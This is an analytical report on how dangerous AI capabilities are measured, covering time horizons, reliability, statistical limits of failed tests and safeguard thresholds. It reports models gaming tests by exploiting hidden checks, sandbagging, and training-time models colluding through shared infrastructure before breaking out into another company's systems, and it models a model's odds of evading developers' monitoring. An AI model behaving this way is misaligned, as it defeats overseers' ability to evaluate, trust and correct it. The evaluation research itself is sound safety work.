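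METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

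### The same models at 80 and 99 percent

All of these figures are for 50 percent success, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon fell to 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50 percent and, by implication, a little over one hour at 80 percent. The 99 percent column below comes from putting these numbers into METR's formula. The last row applies the slopes of the two older models to a 27-hour horizon, so it is only a rough guide to today's models.

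| Model | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | about 30 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h | about 15 seconds |
| A model with a 27-hour horizon | 27 h | about 2.5 to 5 h | about 30 seconds to 6 minutes |

If a company set its AI research threshold at a day's work, or eight hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed it at a 50 percent success rate but fall far below it at 80 percent. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates. If both now double every 3.6 months, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 would delay reaching the threshold by nine months to a year.

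The 99 percent figures are much less trustworthy. The formula rates Opus 4.6 as less dependable on short tasks than the older GPT-5, which is hard to believe. It gives that result only because Opus 4.6's curve is flatter. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

Even the 50 percent figure depends on how a model does on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve could drop more steeply because it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and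 raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying a horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

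Cheating can also distort the count of successes. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In some runs, the model put exploits in its intermediate answers to uncover a task's hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much of what researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did much better at checking on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. The 46 percent figure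 suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most on this work, far below the 27 hours on METR's tasks.

The gap looks even wider at an 80 percent success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's real-work figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, but Naam derived them from general benchmark scores, so they are not METR measurements. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

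For work that software cannot grade, a success rate depends on human judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for its own research, and that its staff found none of the designs good enough.

### Scores without a passing mark

In 2025, some reports gave a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without saying what score would be high enough to worry about. OpenAI's deep research system solved 70 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at such challenges, but did not say what would be sufficient. In biology, o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not say which result would show that they had reached that point.

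Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. "Consistently" refers to reliability, but Google published only scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its biology tests, but it mostly didn't explain what they meant, or which tests led it to decide that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the stronger safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4.

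In their defence, the companies argue that no single score can settle the matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual practice as running several tests and interpreting the results using expert judgment and wider context. One method, the relative assessment, needs no fixed passing score because testers compare the new model with an earlier one. If the new model is generally weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, it is probably safe too. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that comparison does not meet the Forum's standard because Anthropic could not rule out dangerous abilities in Opus 4.

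A company can say, before it runs a test, which results would change its decision. It can do so even though judgment is hard to avoid when the tests are weak proxies, and a rigid passing score could become outdated within months. Meta, for example, published a 75 percent mark for cyber challenges, though the mark is only a first filter.

The 2026 reports have improved more on AI research than on cyber. OpenAI and Google now publish AI research results from real work. OpenAI's overview for Astra gives figures for the model's behaviour. For example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview gives no comparable figure for the hacking ability behind the Critical rating.

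Outside testing does not yet establish whether models have reached developers' thresholds. METR says that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk its threshold is meant to limit. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,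 and outsiders cannot judge whether METR and Anthropic chose the right one.

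## When is one success enough for harm, and when does harm need reliability?

A model that succeeds once in fifty tries may be all one attacker needs but nearly useless to another. This depends on whether the actor can tell a success from a failure, how much a failure sets the actor back, and how many tries the actor gets. The actor is usually a person or group, but it can also be the model itself. If the actor can easily check results, loses little by failing and can try many times, occasional success is enough. Otherwise, the harm depends more on reliability.

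### Five threats

Searching software for flaws is the clearest case in which one success is enough. An attacker can search a private copy of a program, where failed attempts use only computing time and nobody sees them. Some flaws are also easy to confirm. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, looked mainly for memory errors, partly because standard tools detect them automatically. They ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than 20,000 dollars in total and found a serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under 50 dollars, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so an attacker would have to pay for the whole search.

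An attack can be profitable even at a far lower success rate. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used a simulator to look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They counted an exploit as successful if the attacker's balance rose by a set amount. In October 2025, they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, at an average of 1.22 dollars a run. Two runs succeeded, or 0.07 percent. Each success cost 1,738 dollars on average and would have brought in 1,847. Many of the contracts probably had no flaw to find, so this rate may understate the model's ability, but an attacker has to pay for the failed runs too.

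Using an exploit against a live network is a different threat from finding one, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm and the attacker may not get another chance.

Making a biological agent is slow and costly, and a wrong protocol can look as convincing as a right one until someone tries it in a laboratory. CSIS points out that a model does not supply the materials and practical skill this takes. The number of tries someone can make therefore depends on their skill and resources. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. That success rate of about 5 percent was enough for experts whose laboratory could test hundreds of designs. At the same rate, a novice with materials for two tries would have about a 10 percent chance of success, even if they did the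 laboratory work perfectly.

The harm from an influence campaign grows with volume. One persuasive message does almost nothing, so it matters little that a model can write one. A million messages that each sway 1 percent of readers have about the same effect as 100,000 that each sway 10 percent, if each message reaches the same number of people. Volume can therefore make up for low reliability, but only if the messages reach an audience, which is why CSIS considers real political influence difficult even though AI can produce propaganda at scale.

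A model acting against its developers may get only one try, because a failure could lead them to retrain it, shut it down or watch it more closely. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, and that developers notice a failed try with probability *q* and stop the model. If the model otherwise keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before they stop it is:

*p* / (*p* + *q* × (1 − *p*))

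When *p* is 2 percent, the model succeeds 2 percent of the time if developers notice every failure, and 17 percent of the time if they notice one failure in ten. If they notice none, it succeeds eventually. Good monitoring therefore turns a threat that needs one success into one that needs reliability. The same formula applies to a human attacker on a live network.

Noticing a failure is not enough to prevent harm if the response is weak. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Weeks earlier, according to a timeline that CSIS recounts, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it during the break-in.

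| Threat | Can the actor recognise a success? | Cost of a failure | Number of tries | What the harm requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Often, with an automatic test | A few dollars | Thousands | One success |
| Attacking a live, defended network | Usually | Possible detection | Few | Reliability, unless failures go unnoticed |
| Making a biological agent | Only through laboratory work | Time and materials | Few for a novice, more for a laboratory | Reliability for a novice; one success may do for experts |
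| Influence campaign | Slowly and roughly | Little, unless it exposes the campaign | Very many | Volume and average effect |
| Model acting against its developers | Depends on the goal | Retraining, shutdown or closer monitoring | Many, until someone notices | Reliability under good monitoring; one success without it |

### Ten steps in a row

Many harmful plans need a series of steps. If any failure ruins the plan, a ten-step plan in which each step has a 90 percent chance of success will succeed 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the time. If the model instead detects every failure and can try each step up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens once in a thousand times. The plan then succeeds 0.999¹⁰, or 99 percent, of the time.

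The last column of this table assumes that the model notices only half of its failures, and that an unnoticed failure ruins the plan.

| Chance per try at each step | One try per step | Three tries, every failure noticed | Three tries, half of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 76% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 58% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% | 95% |

Recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time, but detects its failures and can try each step up to three times, completes a ten-step plan 76 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a model that is 95 percent accurate but can't retry.

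Real agents are poor at noticing their failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the last. The agents completed 95 percent of requests on average when given each one separately, but only 51 percent of the chains. If each request independently had a 95 percent chance of success, 36 percent of chains would have no failures, close to the 39 percent observed. In the other successful chains, the agent had fixed the earlier failures by the end.

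The agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When asked to judge finished code, they were right 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent when agents were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and were allowed one repair. In a further experiment with two of the models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed. A human attacker who can give that kind of feedback may therefore get much more out of a model than it achieves alone.

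Voting can replace an outside check if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. They asked for each move separately and repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability:

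1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With 99 percent accuracy per answer and no voting, the first mistake comes after about a hundred moves on average. By this formula, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives about a 36 percent chance of a million perfect moves, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99 percent. The models were fairly small, but the researchers had already divided the puzzle into tiny steps, which an attacker can't do without knowing the steps.

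Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also overestimate success on a long task, because a step may be harder inside the task than alone. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked two open models to do either a set number of steps or twice as many. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In the BOBA chains, a request that built on broken code failed about twice as often as one that built on working code. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20 to 48 percent of agent failures on three benchmarks resembled this pattern, though it warns that judging individual steps is subjective. The problem may be smaller for models that reason before they answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites an experiment in which one such model stayed relatively stable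 through a hundred turns.

It's still unclear whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Ord later concluded that the risk falls during a task. Zhao shows that METR's time-horizon curves can't distinguish these two possibilities, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk.

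### What unreliability costs

If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average:

expected cost per success = *c* / *p*

If each attempt costs ten dollars and has a 5 percent chance of success, a success costs 200 dollars on average. An attacker who spends 200 dollars has a 64 percent chance of at least one success, and needs 590 dollars for a 95 percent chance. If the price falls to one dollar, 200 dollars pays for 200 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises above 99.99 percent. An attacker who can check the results then has a practically reliable tool, even though the model still fails 19 times in 20.

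Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70 percent across four generations of Claude models. If the cost of each find in their scan fell by as much, from $1,738 to about $520, the average profit would rise from $109 to more than $1,300. This estimate is rough because the 70 percent figure covers only successful runs, and most of the money in the scan was spent on runs that found nothing.

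Cheaper attempts help less when checking or failure is expensive. If checking an attempt costs *v* and each failure causes a further loss *L*, the formula becomes:

expected cost per success = (*c* + *v*) / *p* + *L* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Suppose an answer from a model costs $10 and testing it in a laboratory costs $5,000. At a 5 percent success rate, and with no further losses, each success costs $100,200 on average. Making the model free would save only $200 per success, but raising its success rate to 50 percent would cut the cost per success to about $10,000. Falling AI prices therefore add much more to the threat from software exploits than to the threat from biological weapons, where better reliability would matter more. The loss *L* is hard to estimate from an average, since most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes.

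*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar divide, with extra computing helping most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. When the limit on cyber tasks was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that leading models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about two hours to about 14. On a set of health questions, where feedback is weaker, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

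### When more tries don't help

Calculations for repeated tries assume that the tries are independent, but attempts often fail for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. The expected figure would be about 60 percent if the runs were independent and METR's fitted success rates were right. Retrying helps when a model failed by chance, but not when it lacks knowledge the task requires.

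The resulting error can be large. In *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), one coding agent solved 76.1 percent of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three, where independent attempts with equal chances would have solved almost 99 percent. It made its attempts one after another in the same context, so earlier mistakes could lead to later ones. A second agent, which started each attempt fresh, solved 33.2 percent of its tasks with one attempt and 49.5 percent with five. It fell short of the 87 percent that the formula gives because some tasks were much harder than others.

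Attackers can get more out of repeated attempts by varying them. Carlini and colleagues directed each run to a different file, which made hundreds of runs less likely to find the same flaw.

Repeated attempts also help less when nobody can tell which ones succeeded. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that common checks, such as software tests, let some wrong solutions through. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts and the check wrongly accepts 5 percent of failures, only about 29 percent of the accepted attempts are real successes, and making more attempts doesn't raise that share. Someone looking for a software flaw can usually try several false leads and keep going, but someone making a biological agent might use up all their materials on them.

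Defenders can also learn from failed tries. Suppose an attacker's first try has a 20 percent chance of success, and defenders halve that chance after every failure. At a steady 20 percent, ten tries would succeed at least once 89 percent of the time, but against these defenders even unlimited tries would succeed only about 35 percent of the time. A test without active defenders can't measure this effect. Targets can also disappear. Four days after an agent in Xiao and colleagues' experiment found one of its two new flaws, a real attacker independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

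### Benchmark success and dependable performance

In their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero for the models that allowed it. Agents still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording that didn't change the meaning of a request. This inconsistency is probably a bigger obstacle for a novice than for an expert, who can reword the request and recognise a better answer.

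Rabanser and colleagues argue that the need for reliability grows with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its errors, but unacceptable if it works alone. The same is true of misuse, since a skilled criminal can use an unreliable model by checking each step, but in a fully automated attack the model has to do the checking.

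The model that completes the most tasks at least once may not be the most reliable. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Opus completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. Someone who could check results and retry would do slightly better with Gemini, but a bank that wanted to leave the work unattended would do better with Opus.

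A similar gap may exist between single hacking skills and whole attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. On longer scenarios that required planning and recovery from failures, its average success rate was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because counting a challenge as solved after one success is more lenient than using an average success rate.

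Success on a benchmark may also fail to carry over to real targets. The best agent in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) scored 61.1 percent at exploiting smart contracts selected for a benchmark. But when the researchers had five agents try to reproduce 22 real attacks, with six hours for each attack, no agent produced a profitable exploit for any of them. The agents often gave up after repeated failures or couldn't combine the necessary steps. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that had been attacked in the real world after its training data ended. It had up to eight attempts at each.

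Even a score of zero in 110 would not rule out a profitable attack. If every combination had the same chance of success, that chance could be as high as about 2.7 percent. GPT-5's scan made a small profit with a success rate of 0.07 percent, because each try cost little more than a dollar and the simulator showed which tries had worked.

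## What does a passed or failed test show about a threshold?

One success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can show that it lacks one, because failures lower the success rate it could plausibly have without ever bringing that rate to zero. A developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold therefore always has incomplete evidence.

### Thirty failures in a row

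Suppose testers give a model thirty tries at an exploit and every try fails. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of thirty failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which this result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If all thirty tries fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For thirty tries, it gives 10 percent.

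A model with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of failing every try in a thirty-try test, so most such tests would miss the ability. An attacker with 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed, because the chance of failing every time is only about 0.004 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit and warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless. They also use the formula to calculate how large a trial must be. By that calculation, testers need 299 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 1 percent. They would need about 4,300 to rule out a success rate of 0.07 percent, at which GPT-5 made a small profit from smart contracts.

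Thirty failures should hardly change anyone's mind about a rare ability. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have a 1 percent chance of writing the exploit on each try or to be unable to write it at all. After thirty failures, they should still think there is a 43 percent probability that the model can write it. After 299 failures, that probability falls to about 5 percent.

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, if the verifier was right and the model didn't copy a published answer. When a test finds no successes, its thoroughness matters as well as its size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. In an AI test, thoroughness means how much the testers did to elicit the capability from the model.

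### Forecasting what a small test misses

Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely a rare behaviour is without waiting for it to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a test of only 100 to 1,000 prompts whether any of tens of thousands of prompts would get dangerous information out of a model. They measured each test prompt's chance of producing the dangerous answer, however small. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate the chance of a particular sentence without sampling millions of answers.

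They then extrapolated from the ten most effective prompts in the test to larger numbers of prompts. In a made-up example, the best of 100 prompts has a success rate of 10⁻⁸, and the best of 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will succeed once in a hundred tries, and the best of 100,000 once in ten. The method assumes that −log *p*, where *p* is the best prompt's success rate, falls as a power of the number of prompts.

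Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the ten best, gave too low an estimate 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure a developer.

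When no highly effective prompts had appeared in the test, the forecasts of how common they would be were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single prompt works reliably. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

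These results come from deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, with prompts of the same kind in both, but real attackers change their prompts when they fail. Most of the experiments also measured only the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword. They correctly forecast whether any prompt would work more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

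Newer methods make each test run more informative. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, examine how safety training changed a model's word probabilities and use this to make its failures more frequent. They then measure the higher failure rate and extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, where direct measurement could take hundreds of thousands of runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and direct more computation to half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Some harmful outputs are rarer still, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language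 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities down to one in a billion. It proposes scoring estimates with a method that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

All this work is more useful for judging safeguards than abilities. It mostly estimates how often a model will do something it can do but normally refuses to. The probability of one sentence doesn't show how likely a model is to produce a working exploit, because a program can be written in countless ways and an attempt may take hours.

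### Adding a margin for better elicitation

OpenAI treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because the methods for drawing out those capabilities and the software around models keep improving. Even so, if a model scores too low to pass the automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. The group can also order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

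The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of these tests is to find an upper limit. It recommends a safety buffer, which is a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation, and points out that OpenAI's framework doesn't mention one.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 20 percent success rate and expects better elicitation to triple a model's score at most. It should act if the model's success rate with current elicitation could be 6.7 percent or more. Thirty failures in a row don't rule that out, because the true rate could still be 9.5 percent, and three times that is above 28 percent. The company would need at least 44 failures in a row.

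Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a margin but didn't quantify it. A model had to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, and unlikely to reach it unless widely available ways of improving a finished model advanced surprisingly fast. Anthropic also planned to consider full testing again after six months of progress in elicitation, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms. For its two AI research thresholds, Anthropic accepted an easier test, and considered both ruled out if a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

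The size of the margin is largely a guess. In AISI's cyber tests, models could reliably complete tasks about seven times longer when the token limit was raised twentyfold. A developer that had tested only with the lower limit and allowed for a doubling in task length would have left far too small a margin.

No statistical margin helps if the model is failing on purpose. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model behaving very differently in a safety or capability test than it would under real conditions. The rule of three assumes that each try is a fresh chance to succeed, but a model that recognises the test and holds back could fail 3,000 tries as easily as thirty. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. Testers would have to estimate that bound from other evidence,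 since the failed attempts don't supply it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

### Tests that are too easy

A pass can also mislead if the test is much easier than the real task. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses but be unable to adapt a protocol to a particular laboratory. A model that can correct an expert's protocol may still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, or who contaminates the sample while measuring a few microlitres. Even a model that helps beginners with single exercises may not get them through the whole process. After each pass, a sceptic can reasonably argue that the result doesn't justify delaying a release, and testers then have to design a harder test.

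This is a reason to start with a test that would convince the sceptic. Researchers could ask people without laboratory training to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in three months, giving each person 50,000 dollars and a secure room equipped like a garage laboratory. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half only the internet. If the group with the AI mentor did much better, it would be hard to deny that the model helps. If both groups did well, the danger would be real, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

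Even this test would need a passing score, and people could disagree about whether it is alarming if 5 percent of the AI group succeeds or only if 50 percent does. The test would also be expensive, so probably small. If the model gave each person a 5 percent chance of success, a group of twenty would produce no successes 36 percent of the time. A harder test therefore makes a pass more convincing but a failure less so. The test could also be harder than the real task, because a group planning an attack might recruit someone who has already worked in a laboratory.

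### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle its doubts about biological risk, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that waited for a conclusive result before adding safeguards would therefore be adding them to an outdated model.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay mathematically. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe ability that any test has detected as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of having detected that a model is past a threshold is:

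1 − exp(−*r* × *d*)

Here *r* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the model has gone past the threshold. If *d* is measured in model generations and *r* is 1, testers have a 63 percent chance of noticing the crossing when the model is one generation past the threshold, and a 95 percent chance when it is three generations past. Tripling the sensitivity gives them a 95 percent chance after one generation.

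Bova and colleagues find that gaps in testing make models look safer than they are and delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. They blame uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between developers, which can discourage investment in tests or stop people from acting on the results. They recommend dividing testing money between tests for the most severe dangers, to limit how late those are discovered, and tests just beyond what current models can do, to track steady progress.

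Their model supports building hard tests early, but a company can't use it to decide whether to act on the result of an easy one. It assumes that an AI model never passes a test for a dangerous capability it doesn't have, so it leaves out false alarms, which are the main objection to easy tests. A reasonable compromise is to add safeguards when an AI model passes the easier tests and remove them if a harder one shows they weren't needed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explicitly leaves that possibility open.

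### "Cannot rule out" as a burden of proof

A company can require evidence that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or evidence that it is safe before leaving them out. A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a capability is taking the second approach. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model needed them. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 in response to preliminary tests.

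This burden of proof can change what a threshold measures. Suppose a threshold requires a model to succeed in half its attempts. Testers make ten attempts, calculate the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate, and multiply it by 1.5 to allow for better elicitation.

| Successes in ten attempts | Upper limit on the true rate | With the margin | Can testers rule out 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
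| 0 | 26% | 39% | Yes |
| 1 | 39% | 59% | No |
| 2 | 51% | 76% | No |

The written threshold concerns reliability, but one success is enough to trigger the safeguards, so in practice the company has an existence threshold. With a margin of two, even ten failures would not clear the model.

More testing can restore the original meaning. If a model succeeds in ten of a hundred attempts, the upper limit is about 16 percent, or about 25 percent with the same margin of 1.5. Testers could therefore rule out a success rate of 50 percent. This rule rewards developers for testing thoroughly, whereas a rule that requires proof of danger rewards them for testing little. It also puts the burden of proof on the party with the best access to the model.

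The drawback is that a precautionary rating reveals less about the model. When a company says it "cannot rule out" an ability, outsiders don't know whether the model came close to the threshold or the tests were poor. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

The standard also depends on who decides whether the evidence is good enough. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it doesn't specify which tests would support such an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

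## Who can use a capability once it exists?

To use a dangerous capability, people need enough skill to get good help from a model and act on it, permission to use the model without its safeguards (or a way around them), and enough money to run it. If they can download the weights, they don't need the developer's permission. Skill was still a strong barrier to advanced biology work in 2025, when most novices failed even with the best models of the time. To prevent cyberattacks, developers now rely mainly on restricting permission, which works only until somebody publishes a downloadable model with the same ability. In late 2026, downloadable models were roughly half a year behind.

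### Skill: what novices can do with a model's help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

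Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

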